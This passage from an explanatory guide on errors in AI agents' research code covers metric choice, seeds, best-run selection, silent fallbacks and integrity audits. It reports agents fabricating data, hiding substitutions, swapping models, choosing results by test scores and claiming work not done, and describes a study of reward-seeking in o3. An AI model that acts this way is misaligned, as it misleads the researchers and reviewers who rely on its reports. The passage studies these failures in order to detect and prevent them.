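Here $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of different shapes in sequence $i$, from 1 to 4, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. A sequence with four shapes therefore counts four times as much as a sequence with one. Color-weighted accuracy (CWA) does the same with colors.

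To make the metrics disagree, Luo and colleagues flipped test labels at a rate of 30% in one of two groups. Flips among sequences with all four shapes lower SWA more, and flips among sequences with all four colors lower CWA more. A simple baseline model scored about 95% on both metrics before the flips. Its SWA was 68.0% and its CWA 71.5% after the shape flips, and its SWA was 66.6% and its CWA 61.6% after the color flips. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher number.

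Each system did 40 runs, half with SWA listed first in the instructions and half with CWA first. When SWA came first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which SWA was less flattering. According to its logs, it chose SWA while planning, before it had any results. When CWA came first, Agent Laboratory reported both metrics in 17 runs and only SWA in 3. SWA was more flattering in those 3 runs, but that is too few to show a preference.

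Luo and colleagues concluded that neither system reported selectively. However, the AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and instead used something else, such as F1, training loss or a measure of its own. The person who wrote the instructions would notice the change, but someone who read only the finished paper would have no reason to suspect it.

The benchmark experiment used 20 datasets in five tiers of difficulty. Luo and colleagues gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled their order for every run and asked the systems to pick four. Each dataset came with its best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets.

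Agent Laboratory selected datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Without the previous scores, it did so 79.6% of the time. The order was random, so this habit did not favor easy datasets in the experiment, but in a real list the first few entries might be the oldest, the best known or the easiest.

When The AI Scientist v2 was given the scores, 47.1% of its dataset choices came from the easiest tier, compared with 18.0% when it wasn't. An even spread across tiers would be 20%. These figures come from research plans that the system never carried out, and only 350 of the 1,000 plans written with scores (308 without) named their datasets. If the system had carried out such a plan, the results table would have shown high scores on a few datasets but would not have shown that harder ones were available.

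### When the judge gets the wrong text

Many evaluations use a language model as a judge, and it will usually return a verdict on whatever text the code sends. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports several errors of this kind in a project that measured how well models find faults in code, results and data. An AI agent, Claude, designed, ran, analyzed and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction.

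In a study by Dong, the models were supposed to see some of the tests for each task. The code copied those tests out of their class but left out the line that opens the class, so the excerpt was invalid code in all 300 tasks. The scoring step ran the complete version of the tests and worked normally. Fixing the excerpts introduced a new fault in 26 tasks. Dong closed the study after a third run, with about $82 spent and no usable number.

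In another case, missing data inflated an effect. Dong tested whether auditors tend to miss bugs when the specification, the written description of what a program should do, leaves the correct behavior open. A model rated whether the specification was open in this way for each missed bug and each caught bug. In the caught group, 42 of 53 entries lacked the inputs on which the program had failed, and the model answered "cannot tell" for all 42. Hardly any caught bugs could then count as having an open specification, and the difference between the groups was 54.2 percentage points. After the error was fixed, it was 19.8. The model's answers vary between runs, so the fix may not explain the whole change, but the error had favored the hypothesis. It was discovered because the share of "cannot tell" answers exceeded a limit the agent had set in advance.

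Sometimes such an error is visible in the results table alone. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter describes a paper in which two systems had identical scores. That seemed unlikely, so his team investigated and found a bug in the code that prepared the systems' outputs for evaluation.

### 384 readings of the wrong program

Dong also reports an error that got past every automated check in a study of whether auditors find more bugs when the specification is clearer. The study used 32 programs with bugs that auditors had missed. An auditor model read each program four times with each of three versions of its specification, for a total of 384 readings. The versions were the original, one with an added rule meant to settle the unclear point, and a placebo with an addition of the same length.

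A model had written the programs in two rounds, so the same problem could have two different programs. The study needed the particular program that had failed its hidden tests, but the code used a field that held one program per problem. With invented names, the mistake looks like this:

```python
code = problems[item.problem_id].program     # wrong: one program per problem
code = instances[item.instance_id].program   # right: the program that failed
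```

For all 384 readings, the auditor received the wrong program. Automated gates, which had to pass before the study could continue, checked that the code was the same across the three versions of the specification, since only the specification should differ. The gates passed because the same wrong program appeared with all three versions.

A results table would not have revealed the error either. It would have shown how often the auditor identified the bug under each specification, with the same number of readings for each. If the wrong program did not contain the bug, the auditor could not have identified it under any specification, and the table would have looked like evidence that clearer specifications don't help.

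The agent discovered the mistake while reading a sheet prepared for grading the auditor's findings. One program on the sheet returned a result that did not fit the sheet's description of that program's hidden tests. Neither the gates nor the reviewing model had found the problem, and Dong does not know what other errors of this kind remain.

The gates failed because they compared the programs only with one another. The code could have stored a fingerprint of each program when it failed its hidden tests, and checked the fingerprint again just before sending the program to the auditor:

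```python
assert fingerprint(code) == item.fingerprint_when_tested
```

Rerunning the hidden tests at that point would also have helped, but less reliably. A correct program used in place of a faulty one would have passed, revealing the mistake. If both programs for a problem were faulty, both would have failed, and the code would have had to compare the individual failures to tell them apart.

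## Seeds that do nothing and the choice of the best run

Even with a clean split and a suitable metric, the probe's score depends partly on chance. Repeating the experiment with different random choices will change the score, perhaps by several points. A single run is therefore weak evidence about the method, and anyone who repeats the experiment often enough will eventually get an impressive score by luck.

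### What a seed fixes

A program's random numbers usually come from a formula that calculates each one from the one before. The seed is the starting point, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. An experiment may use that sequence to set a neural network's initial weights, shuffle the training data, split off the test set, or choose words when a language model writes its answers.

In the probe example, the seed mainly affects the data split, and the answers if the researcher generates new ones. It hardly affects training, because logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and training ends up close to it from any starting point.

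A seed can't make everything repeatable. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used neural network library, warns that the same seed can give different results on another release of the library, another platform, or a GPU instead of an ordinary processor. Some GPU operations add numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish, and because of rounding, the order affects the sum. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can grow over thousands of training steps. PyTorch has a setting that uses repeatable versions of these operations where they exist and stops the program where they don't, but it often makes training slower.

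A seed in the researcher's script also has no effect on a model that runs on another company's servers. The company may offer its own seed setting, but updates to the model or changes in hardware can still change the answers. A saved copy of the answers is the only dependable record of them.

### Seeds that never reach the random numbers

Samsonau used scicode-lint, a tool that searches scientific code for methodological mistakes, and found one in a published vocoder, a program that synthesizes speech. The program accepts a `--random-state` option but never passes the value to the generators that produce its random numbers. A researcher who runs it twice with the same value will get two different data splits and no warning. With invented names, the mistake looks like this:

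```python
parser.add_argument("--random-state", type=int, default=0)
args = parser.parse_args()

np.random.shuffle(scenarios)                     # wrong: ignores the option
np.random.default_rng(args.random_state).shuffle(scenarios)   # right
```

The reverse also happens, when a seed should make the runs differ and doesn't:

```python
for seed in range(5):
    splitter = GroupShuffleSplit(n_splits=1, test_size=0.2,
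                                 random_state=0)          # should be seed
    train, test = next(splitter.split(H, y, groups=scenario_id))
    probe = LogisticRegression(random_state=seed).fit(H[train], y[train])
    scores.append(probe.score(H[test], y[test]))
```

All five runs use the same split, and `random_state` has no effect on `LogisticRegression` with scikit-learn's default settings, so the code prints the same score five times. The paper reports "91.0 ± 0.0 over five seeds". An experienced reader would probably be suspicious of the zero spread.

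A seed that only partly works is harder to notice. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper about models that process images and text, discloses such a case in its own training code. The seed controlled the initial weights but not the order of the training data, so three supposedly independent runs used the data in the same order. Their scores still differed, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 points. The paper keeps these figures as a lower bound on the true variation and argues that they are about as large as a reviewer would expect. A reviewer therefore could not have found the bug from the results.

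Data loading can also repeat random numbers. Programs often divide this work among several processes, called workers. On some systems, each worker starts as a copy of the main program, including the state of its random number generator. *DataLoader workers generate the same random augmentations* is a PyTorch forum thread about workers that all make the same "random" changes to images. If four such workers add noise to the probe's 800 training answers, they produce only 200 different noise patterns, so the training data is less varied than the researcher thinks. PyTorch's loader now gives each worker a different seed, but according to PyTorch, some libraries use their own generator objects, which programmers have to seed separately.

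Finally, a method and its baseline can end up with different test sets even though the seed works:

```python
np.random.seed(0)
probe_score = evaluate(probe, random_split(H, y))
baseline_score = evaluate(baseline, random_split(H, y))   # a different split
```

The second call continues the random sequence where the first one stopped, so it splits the data differently. One test set may happen to be easier than the other. The script prints the same two scores every time, so rerunning it won't reveal the problem. The code should split the data once and use that split for both scores.

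### How much a score varies by chance

If the probe gets 90% of the 200 test answers right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1 percentage points. This is the sampling error: the same probe would have scored somewhat differently on another 200 answers. The formula treats the answers as independent, but they are paraphrases of only 40 scenarios. In the extreme case where the probe gets either all five paraphrases of a scenario right or all five wrong, 40 replaces 200 in the formula and the standard error is 4.7 points.

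If we again treat the answers as independent, the gap between two methods that each score about 90% on separate test sets has a standard error of 3.0 points. On a shared test set, the gap depends only on the answers that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. With 10 such answers, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the changing split in the code above nearly doubles it.

Retraining adds a different kind of variation, because the model changes while the test set stays the same. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The usual error bar for this 1,000-question test was ±3.4 points, which covers only sampling error. Before running the experiment, they had spent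 several weeks building five more training datasets because accuracy was not improving. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7 points between the best and worst seeds.

Two of the scores are nearly equal and the third is far lower, which looks more like an occasional training failure than ordinary scatter. In the low-scoring run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line the prompt required, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three may fail like this, but three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

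Other recent measurements are mostly smaller. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex trained small language models, and most standard deviations across three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points, though one reached 6.9. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) ran the same models five times on 200 tasks, randomly sampling their outputs without retraining, and also found 1 to 3 points. When *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) switched off random sampling, the standard deviation across three runs was below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured.

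A small spread between runs doesn't mean that the score is precise. As *VANTAGE-Bench* warns, repeated runs on the same questions can't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. If runs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{run}$ and the sampling error is $\sigma_{test}$, the average of $n$ runs on one test set has a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{run}^2}{n} + \sigma_{test}^2}$$

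With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and a standard error of 2.1 points from the test set, the combined standard error is 2.9 points for one run and 2.3 for the mean of five. More runs cannot bring it below 2.1 because that requires a larger test set. An agent that calculates the error bar only from the spread of the five runs will report ±0.9.

Separating a real improvement from the variation between runs can take more runs than people usually do. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the number of runs per method as

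$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma_{run}}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

They would have needed about 11 runs per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either.

### Keeping the highest score

Suppose an agent runs a method five times and reports only the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ scores exceeds the method's true mean by $\kappa_n \sigma$ on average, where $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For five runs, $\kappa_5$ is about 1.16, so a standard deviation of 2 points adds about 2.3 points without any improvement in the method. By the formula above, an agent would need 16 runs per method to show that a gain of this size was real.

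If the baseline is equally good but ran only once, the best of the method's five runs will beat it five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest.

A researcher who only wants a working detector can still keep the model from the best run, provided they chose it using the validation set. Crediting the method with that run's extra points is a mistake, because the next person to use the method should expect an average run.

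How much of the winner's lead will hold up on new data depends on how much the candidates really differ. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$ and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of $e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is about

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

With $s = 2$ and $e = 2.1$, slightly less than half of the lead is real.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this model on an automated version of the problem. Small Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements,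 so the loop had many chances to accept a rewrite that scored higher only by luck.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably produce better instructions. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used in the selection did remove the average bias from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Selecting the highest score also favors bugs that raise scores. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent searching for the best program to predict which of two chatbots people would prefer. One program stored the correct outcomes as text, but the scoring function expected numbers. Because nothing matched, the function returned an error of 0.0, a perfect result, whatever the program predicted. The search kept this program as its best candidate, and no correct program could have displaced it.

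The table compares the two effects as the number of attempts grows. It assumes a standard deviation of 2 points and, for illustration, a 5% chance that each attempt contains a bug that lifts its score above the score of every correct attempt.

| Attempts | Average gain from luck | Chance that the winner has a bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 23% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 64% |
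| 100 | 5.0 points | 99% |

As the number of attempts grows, the gain from luck increases slowly, while the chance of selecting a result with a bug rises quickly. In practice this chance would rise less steeply, because an agent reuses code between attempts and the bugs are not independent. Still, a bug that would be rare in a single experiment can become common among the results selected from long searches.

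People have always been able to rerun an experiment until they liked the result, but each attempt took them time. Someone who spends an afternoon on each version might try five in a week, while an agent can try a hundred overnight if each one takes little compute. The researcher may then see only the best result, without knowing how many attempts came before it.

### Two systems that choose by test score

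Luo and colleagues tested whether test scores influence which attempts Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 select. Both systems use a language model to judge their own finished attempts and pick the one to develop further or report.

For each of 20 projects on their symbol-sequence task, Luo and colleagues took five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each set, reversing the test scores by hand and leaving everything else unchanged. The attempt with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and vice versa. Each system chose ten times from each version of each project's set, making 200 choices per version. If the test scores had no influence, the choices should have been about the same for both versions.

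| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores clearly influenced both systems. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the attempt with the worst training and validation scores about half the time, having never chosen it before. Agent Laboratory still chose the top-ranked attempt most often, but much less often than before. Agent Laboratory grades each attempt separately, while The AI Scientist v2 evaluates all five together. Evaluating them together may make differences in test scores more noticeable, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

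The reversed sets are also much more extreme than ordinary research. Attempts that do well on validation data usually do well on test data too, so choosing by test score would often pick the same winner. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many points choosing by test score adds to published results. Developers can remove the problem by withholding the test scores until the system has chosen.

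### What an outsider can confirm

An outsider cannot tell from the final code alone whether a reported score was the best of many runs. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released seeds, execution traces or both. They did not test whether the released code still runs.

They also found that 16 of the 24 systems disclosed how they selected their results. That count is less certain, because when a second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts, the result matched the original classification in 90% of cases for released material but in only 60% for disclosure of selection.

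An outsider who has only the code can check it for leaks and scoring errors and rerun the experiment. Suppose the paper reports 91% for a probe and the new run gives 87%. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a 4-point gap is not unusual. The outsider can't tell whether the 91% came from a slightly lucky run, the best of a hundred runs, or no run at all.

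With a working seed, the outsider could repeat the original run and confirm that the code produces 91%, at least on similar hardware and with the same software versions. If the experiment calls a remote model, the outsider would also need the model's saved answers. But the outsider can't learn anything from the seed about the runs that the agent discarded, and would need a trace that includes those runs to count them.

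## Code that runs a different experiment from the one requested

An agent's program may run a different experiment from the one requested, even if it splits the data properly, uses a suitable metric and fixes the seed. It might use made-up data because a download failed, load a smaller model because the requested one didn't fit in memory, or skip a step of the method. If the write-up describes the plan instead of what the program did, readers will think the result came from the planned experiment.

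Many of these changes start with a silent fallback, which is code that continues after a failed step by substituting a default value, a placeholder or invented data.

### How a missing file becomes a finding

Suppose the agent in the probe example tests 30 layers of the model, and each layer's activations are in a separate file. It writes this function to load them:

```python
# Silent fallback
def load_layer(k):
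    try:
        return np.load(f"activations/layer_{k}.npy")
    except Exception:
        return np.zeros((1000, 4096))
```

If Python fails to read the file for any reason, it jumps to the `except` line, and the function returns a table of zeros with the right shape (1,000 answers with 4,096 activations each).

Now suppose the file for layer 3 is damaged. Every activation is 0, so $w \cdot h$ is 0 whatever the weights are, and the probe's formula shrinks to

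$$p(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b}}$$

The probe's output is the same number for every answer. Training adjusts $b$ until that number matches the share of deceptive answers in the training data, about 10%, so this is another probe that labels every answer honest and still gets 90% accuracy. Its AUC is exactly 50% because it never ranks one answer above another. The agent reports that layer 3 carries no information about deception, although the program never read layer 3.

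Readers have little reason to doubt a result of 50%, since Boxo and colleagues found accuracy near 50% in the early layers of real models. But a result of exactly 50% is a clue that there is a bug. If a probe is only guessing, its AUC on 20 deceptive and 180 honest answers has a standard error of about 6.8 points, so it will rarely be 50.0%. If the fallback returns random numbers instead of zeros, the AUC will vary in the same way and won't reveal the bug.

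A fallback can also raise the score. Suppose each answer has its own file, and long answers fail to save more often. If deceptive answers tend to be longer, they are more likely to be replaced by rows of zeros, and the probe can use the zeros to detect them.

The safer version has no fallback:

```python
# Stops with an error
def load_layer(k):
    H = np.load(f"activations/layer_{k}.npy")
    if H.shape != (1000, 4096) or not H.any(axis=1).all():
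        raise ValueError(f"Layer {k}: wrong shape or rows of zeros")
    return H
```

A missing or damaged file now stops the program. The extra check also stops it if the file loads but has the wrong shape or contains rows of zeros.

Code in published experiments can also record a default choice when a model gives no readable reply. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the code tried up to ten times to get a readable choice from a language model, after which it could record the choice as "GREEN". The paper discloses this and reports that no such failures occurred with the model in its main experiments. With a less reliable model, the data could have contained many choices that no model had made. The code saved an error message next to each default, but an analysis that only counted choices would have treated the defaults as real ones.

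*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that closely resembles the probe example. The paper catalogues 28 incidents from four agent systems that the team built for climate and Earth science. In one incident, a software change broke the literature search component. The system recorded each crash as an empty search result, told users that it had found no relevant documents, and answered their questions anyway.

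### Substitutes for data and models

Agents sometimes invent an entire dataset. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) includes tasks that no agent could complete honestly. One task came with a sensor data file that had column headings but no readings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that the file didn't mention. The agent had written a script to generate the data, so tracing these numbers to a run would not have exposed the problem, and somebody would have had to open the original file.

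Kuznetsov and colleagues caught their agents doing something similar after failed downloads. The agents filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers.

Replacing one real source with another can be harder to spot. In another of their incidents, a study was supposed to use ten climate models, including three high-resolution ones chosen because they represent the region's mountains. A later session replaced those three with standard-resolution versions and presented the result as coming from "the ten selected models". Footnotes mentioned smaller substitutions, but not this one.

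The same could happen with the deception probe. If the requested language model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, the code might load a smaller one from the same family. Boxo and colleagues found that probes do much worse in small models, so the agent could report that probes fail on a large model after testing only a small one.

Shortcuts that save time can have a similar effect:

```python
answers = answers[:100]   # quick test
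```

An agent may add a line that keeps only the first 100 answers in the dataset, which is a sensible way to check that a program works before a long run, but it may forget to remove the line. If the answers are in order of scenario, the program then uses only 20 scenarios. A test set of four scenarios has 20 answers, of which about two are deceptive. With two deceptive answers, recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Using a subset is legitimate if the paper reports it, but Luo and colleagues found papers that did not.

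*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides an early measurement of how often agents use substitute data. It is now mainly of historical interest because the agent was Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues had the agent carry out experiments for ten machine-learning tasks. Language models with access to the code and logs judged the results and found that they relied on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of the ten tasks. The paper's general claim that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases appears to be based on this count. With only ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%.

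Human reviewers noticed some of the problems without reading the code. One pointed out that random sampling should have scored close to 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. In a separate analysis, people confirmed faked results in more than half of ten papers, but they checked only the evidence the model judges had collected, so they were unlikely to find cases the judges had missed.

Chen and colleagues also found that one invalid result arose because the agent had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead, even though its instructions prohibited fake data. Those instructions required a script that ran without errors, and a script that makes up data can easily meet that requirement.

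### Parts of the method left out

An agent can leave out part of the requested method even when no error has occurred. Suppose a researcher is training a probe to detect deceptive answers and wants each deceptive answer to count nine times as much as an honest one, because deceptive answers are rare. If the agent forgets this weighting, every later step still runs, but the probe flags fewer answers as deceptive.

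Agents can skip a step even when they have the information it requires. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an evaluation by Zhou and colleagues in which an agent analyzed the water balance of river basins. The agent did not weight the data by how much of each grid cell was land, although it had received a description of the data and its script had located the variable for cell area. Its figure still looked right, with values within a few percent of the correct ones. In one of Kuznetsov and colleagues' own incidents, an agent found the correct file of cell areas but still used a rough approximation based on latitude.

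Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EXP-Bench*, looked for omissions on a larger scale. Their results are also historical, with models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They built 461 tasks from 51 published AI papers. For each task, the agent received a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. A model judge then compared the agent's design, code and conclusion with the original. The most common failures were:

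| Phase | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Variables incomplete or misclassified | 16.05% |
| Implementation | Essential components missing | 39.71% |
| Execution | Software environment set up wrongly | 29.38% |
| Execution | Errors in scripts or files | 23.84% |
| Conclusion | Content missing | 26.18% |
| Conclusion | Results misinterpreted | 19.66% |

These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they are probably shares of the failures within each phase. They don't mean that 39.71% of all experiments lacked an essential component.

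The missing components included Mixup and CutMix, which blend training images to make a model more robust. A typical misinterpretation was to claim that a technique improved a compressed model when there was no comparison with the same compressed model without the technique.

Kon and colleagues also ran some of the agents' programs, after discarding cases in which a monitor had found fake data or other prohibited shortcuts. Their percentages work out to 246 programs that ran successfully, of which the judge considered only 56 appropriate for the task. With Amazon Nova Pro in the coding agent OpenHands, 15 of 56 programs ran, and the judge considered none of them appropriate. The judge may have been too strict, because it compared each program with a single reference and could have mistaken a valid alternative for an omission. Even so, a successful run was weak evidence that the agent had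 implemented the requested experiment.

### Settings that change before the run

Sometimes the agent writes the correct program, but something else changes it. An O'Reilly article describes an overnight run, based on Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which an agent tried to improve the training of a small language model. The agent edited one file, trained the model for five minutes, and kept the edit if the model improved. It saved each version in Git.

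The agent completed 40 experiments, kept nine of the edits and reduced the model's validation loss by 5.9%. But experiments 30 to 38 produced no edits worth keeping, so the article's author read the logs. Every time the agent saved the file, a linter on the rented machine had been changing a learning rate, which controls how far the model's weights move at each training step, from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent compared the versions in Git but never checked the running configuration. From some point on, every experiment used a learning rate the agent had not chosen, and the agent's log recorded the wrong value.

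The author estimates that this wasted about four hours of computing. That is hard to verify because the lower learning rate may not have caused the plateau, since searches like this often find fewer improvements as they go on. The article also doesn't name the linter or explain why it would change a number, which linters don't normally do. Still, those experiments ran at a learning rate of 0.3, whether or not that made their results worse.

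The author plans to check that the file is unchanged before each experiment. It would also help to check the setting inside the running program:

```python
assert optimizer.param_groups[0]["lr"] == planned_lr
```

This line catches changes to the file, and also cases where the file is correct but another part of the program overrides the setting.

Saved intermediate results can cause a similar mismatch. One of Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems stored downloaded climate data by variable, years and region, but not by month. When an agent requested the whole year, it got an earlier file that covered only June to August. The program reported finding the data in storage but didn't mention the months, and the incomplete data became the baseline for comparing several climate models. The same thing would happen in the probe example if the agent saved activations by layer number alone and then switched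 to another language model. The program would load the old model's activations and report the results under the new model's name.

### Why agents write such code

One explanation is that agents have learned habits that suit other kinds of software. In Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents*, the computational biologist Matsen points out that a web server should keep running whatever input it gets, so programmers write defensive code, which uses defaults for unexpected cases and catches errors without stopping. Matsen wants a scientific program to stop at the first sign that the data differ from his expectations. He thinks Claude writes defensive code because it was trained to program well on the average task, where defensive code is usually good.

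Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation. They suspect that Claude Code has learned to prioritize output that looks complete and error-free, and therefore makes up plausible results when it can't get real ones.

Yang and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving seven models three tasks with empty or badly insufficient data. They ran each combination of model and task three times under two sets of instructions, one that forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, and one without those restrictions.

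| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
| Fabricated data without disclosing it | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the pressure made agents hide the substitution but had little effect on whether they made it. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper also states that every model generated data in all three tasks, which doesn't fit these counts. The three repeated runs also usually gave the same outcome, so there are fewer than 63 independent observations. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining tendency to training that rewards continuing over stopping, but they didn't train any models, so the experiment can't show whether that is the cause.

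*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, examined training using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In reinforcement learning of this kind, an automated grader scores the model's output, and high scores reinforce the behavior that produced them. Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. The documents for one copy claimed that the grader rewarded completing the task, and those for the other claimed that it rewarded honesty.

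They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In separate tests of coding style, including defensive coding, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more closely.

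This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes the grader wants. It doesn't show that real graders reward defensive code or results that merely look complete, so both explanations for silent fallbacks remain conjectures about training, and both could be true. Defensive habits would lead agents to write fallbacks before anything has gone wrong, while a preference for completion would lead them to add substitutes mainly after a failure, as in the case Chen and colleagues traced. Researchers could test these predictions by checking in the traces when agents wrote each fallback.

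The message an agent receives after an error can also affect whether it fabricates results. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) blocked a coding agent's access to the data it needed, so any results file it wrote had to be fabricated. The agent wrote one in 33% of runs with the small open model Qwen3-8B and in 50% with Qwen3-32B. When the system repeated the error message and added guidance to stop and tell the user, the agent wrote none. The experiment used only six tasks per model and condition, but the result suggests that some substitutions are easy to prevent.

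An agent may sometimes change an experiment because of an unrelated instruction. In his post on Marginally Interesting, Braun writes that he asked his agent why it had added the unrequested time limit to his simulation, and it couldn't explain. He suspects it was still following an earlier warning about slow database queries.

### Making the program stop

Matsen's remedy is a rule in his agent's standing instructions. It prohibits silent fallbacks and states that "code must fail immediately when expected conditions aren't met", with an error message that explains what was missing. For example, if the requested model isn't available, the program should stop and name the missing model instead of using the first one it finds.

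Matsen doesn't measure how well the rule works, and agents don't always follow such instructions. Braun told his agent to explain what its scripts were doing, because he often couldn't see them. He marked the instructions as important and critical, but the agent still didn't follow them about 80% of the time.

Stopping immediately can also leave most of an experiment unrun. If the agent tests 30 layers overnight and the file for layer 3 is damaged, the researcher will find only two results in the morning. The program could instead enter "not run" for layer 3 in the results table and continue with the other layers. Kuznetsov and colleagues adopted a similar rule after finding invented climate data in an early version of one system. A tool that can't reach its real source must now report the failure explicitly and name what is missing. They also added a check that stops any program using random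 numbers as model output.

Recording a failure helps only if later steps account for it. If the program marks layer 3 as NaN, Python's usual value for a missing number, a later line that averages the layers with `np.nanmean` will leave it out without a warning. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a similar mistake in an agent system in regular use. The system's summary counted checks with the status "fail" but not those with the status "error", so it omitted checks that had crashed and reported that every condition held. In the same system, 67 checks passed for months because the program looked for their code in the wrong place and ran empty code, which can't fail. The mistake was found only when a deliberate fault failed to trigger a new check.

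## How often agents' finished work contains such errors

Most of the errors described so far were found because somebody was suspicious or had designed a test to catch them, so they are a poor guide to how common such errors are. A better estimate requires grading a whole batch of finished work, including the papers that look fine. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with 135 papers by nine AI agents.

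### What the integrity gate tests

Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. One follow-up, for example, was to measure how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification with the scientist's conditions for success. The agents had internet access and no time limit, and Lee and colleagues restarted any that stopped early, up to five times. Each agent had to submit a paper for every follow-up, with its code and logs.

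Every submission then faced three gates:

- Integrity: the paper has to be an honest account of the work. For example, its numbers must trace to the logs, and the method it describes must match the code.
- Completeness: all the required files have to be there, such as a training log for each seed.
- Sufficiency: the work has to meet the conditions that the scientist set.

The agents knew all the conditions in advance, but only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity gate. One of those 21 was also complete, and none met the scientist's conditions.

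Among the 114 submissions that failed on integrity, the most common problems were a mismatch between the paper and the code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the logs (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68). Many had several of these problems. Only two submissions had hard-coded results.

In 23 submissions, the agent used held-out data during development, a form of data leakage. That would be 17% of all the papers, but the figure is uncertain. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who reviewed the same judgments, list test-set leakage among the criteria that agents almost never failed. The two teams may have grouped the criteria differently.

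The count of mismatches between paper and code includes cases where the code leaves out part of the method and cases where the code is fine but the paper describes it wrongly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give examples from the judge's explanations. One paper described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. Others reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

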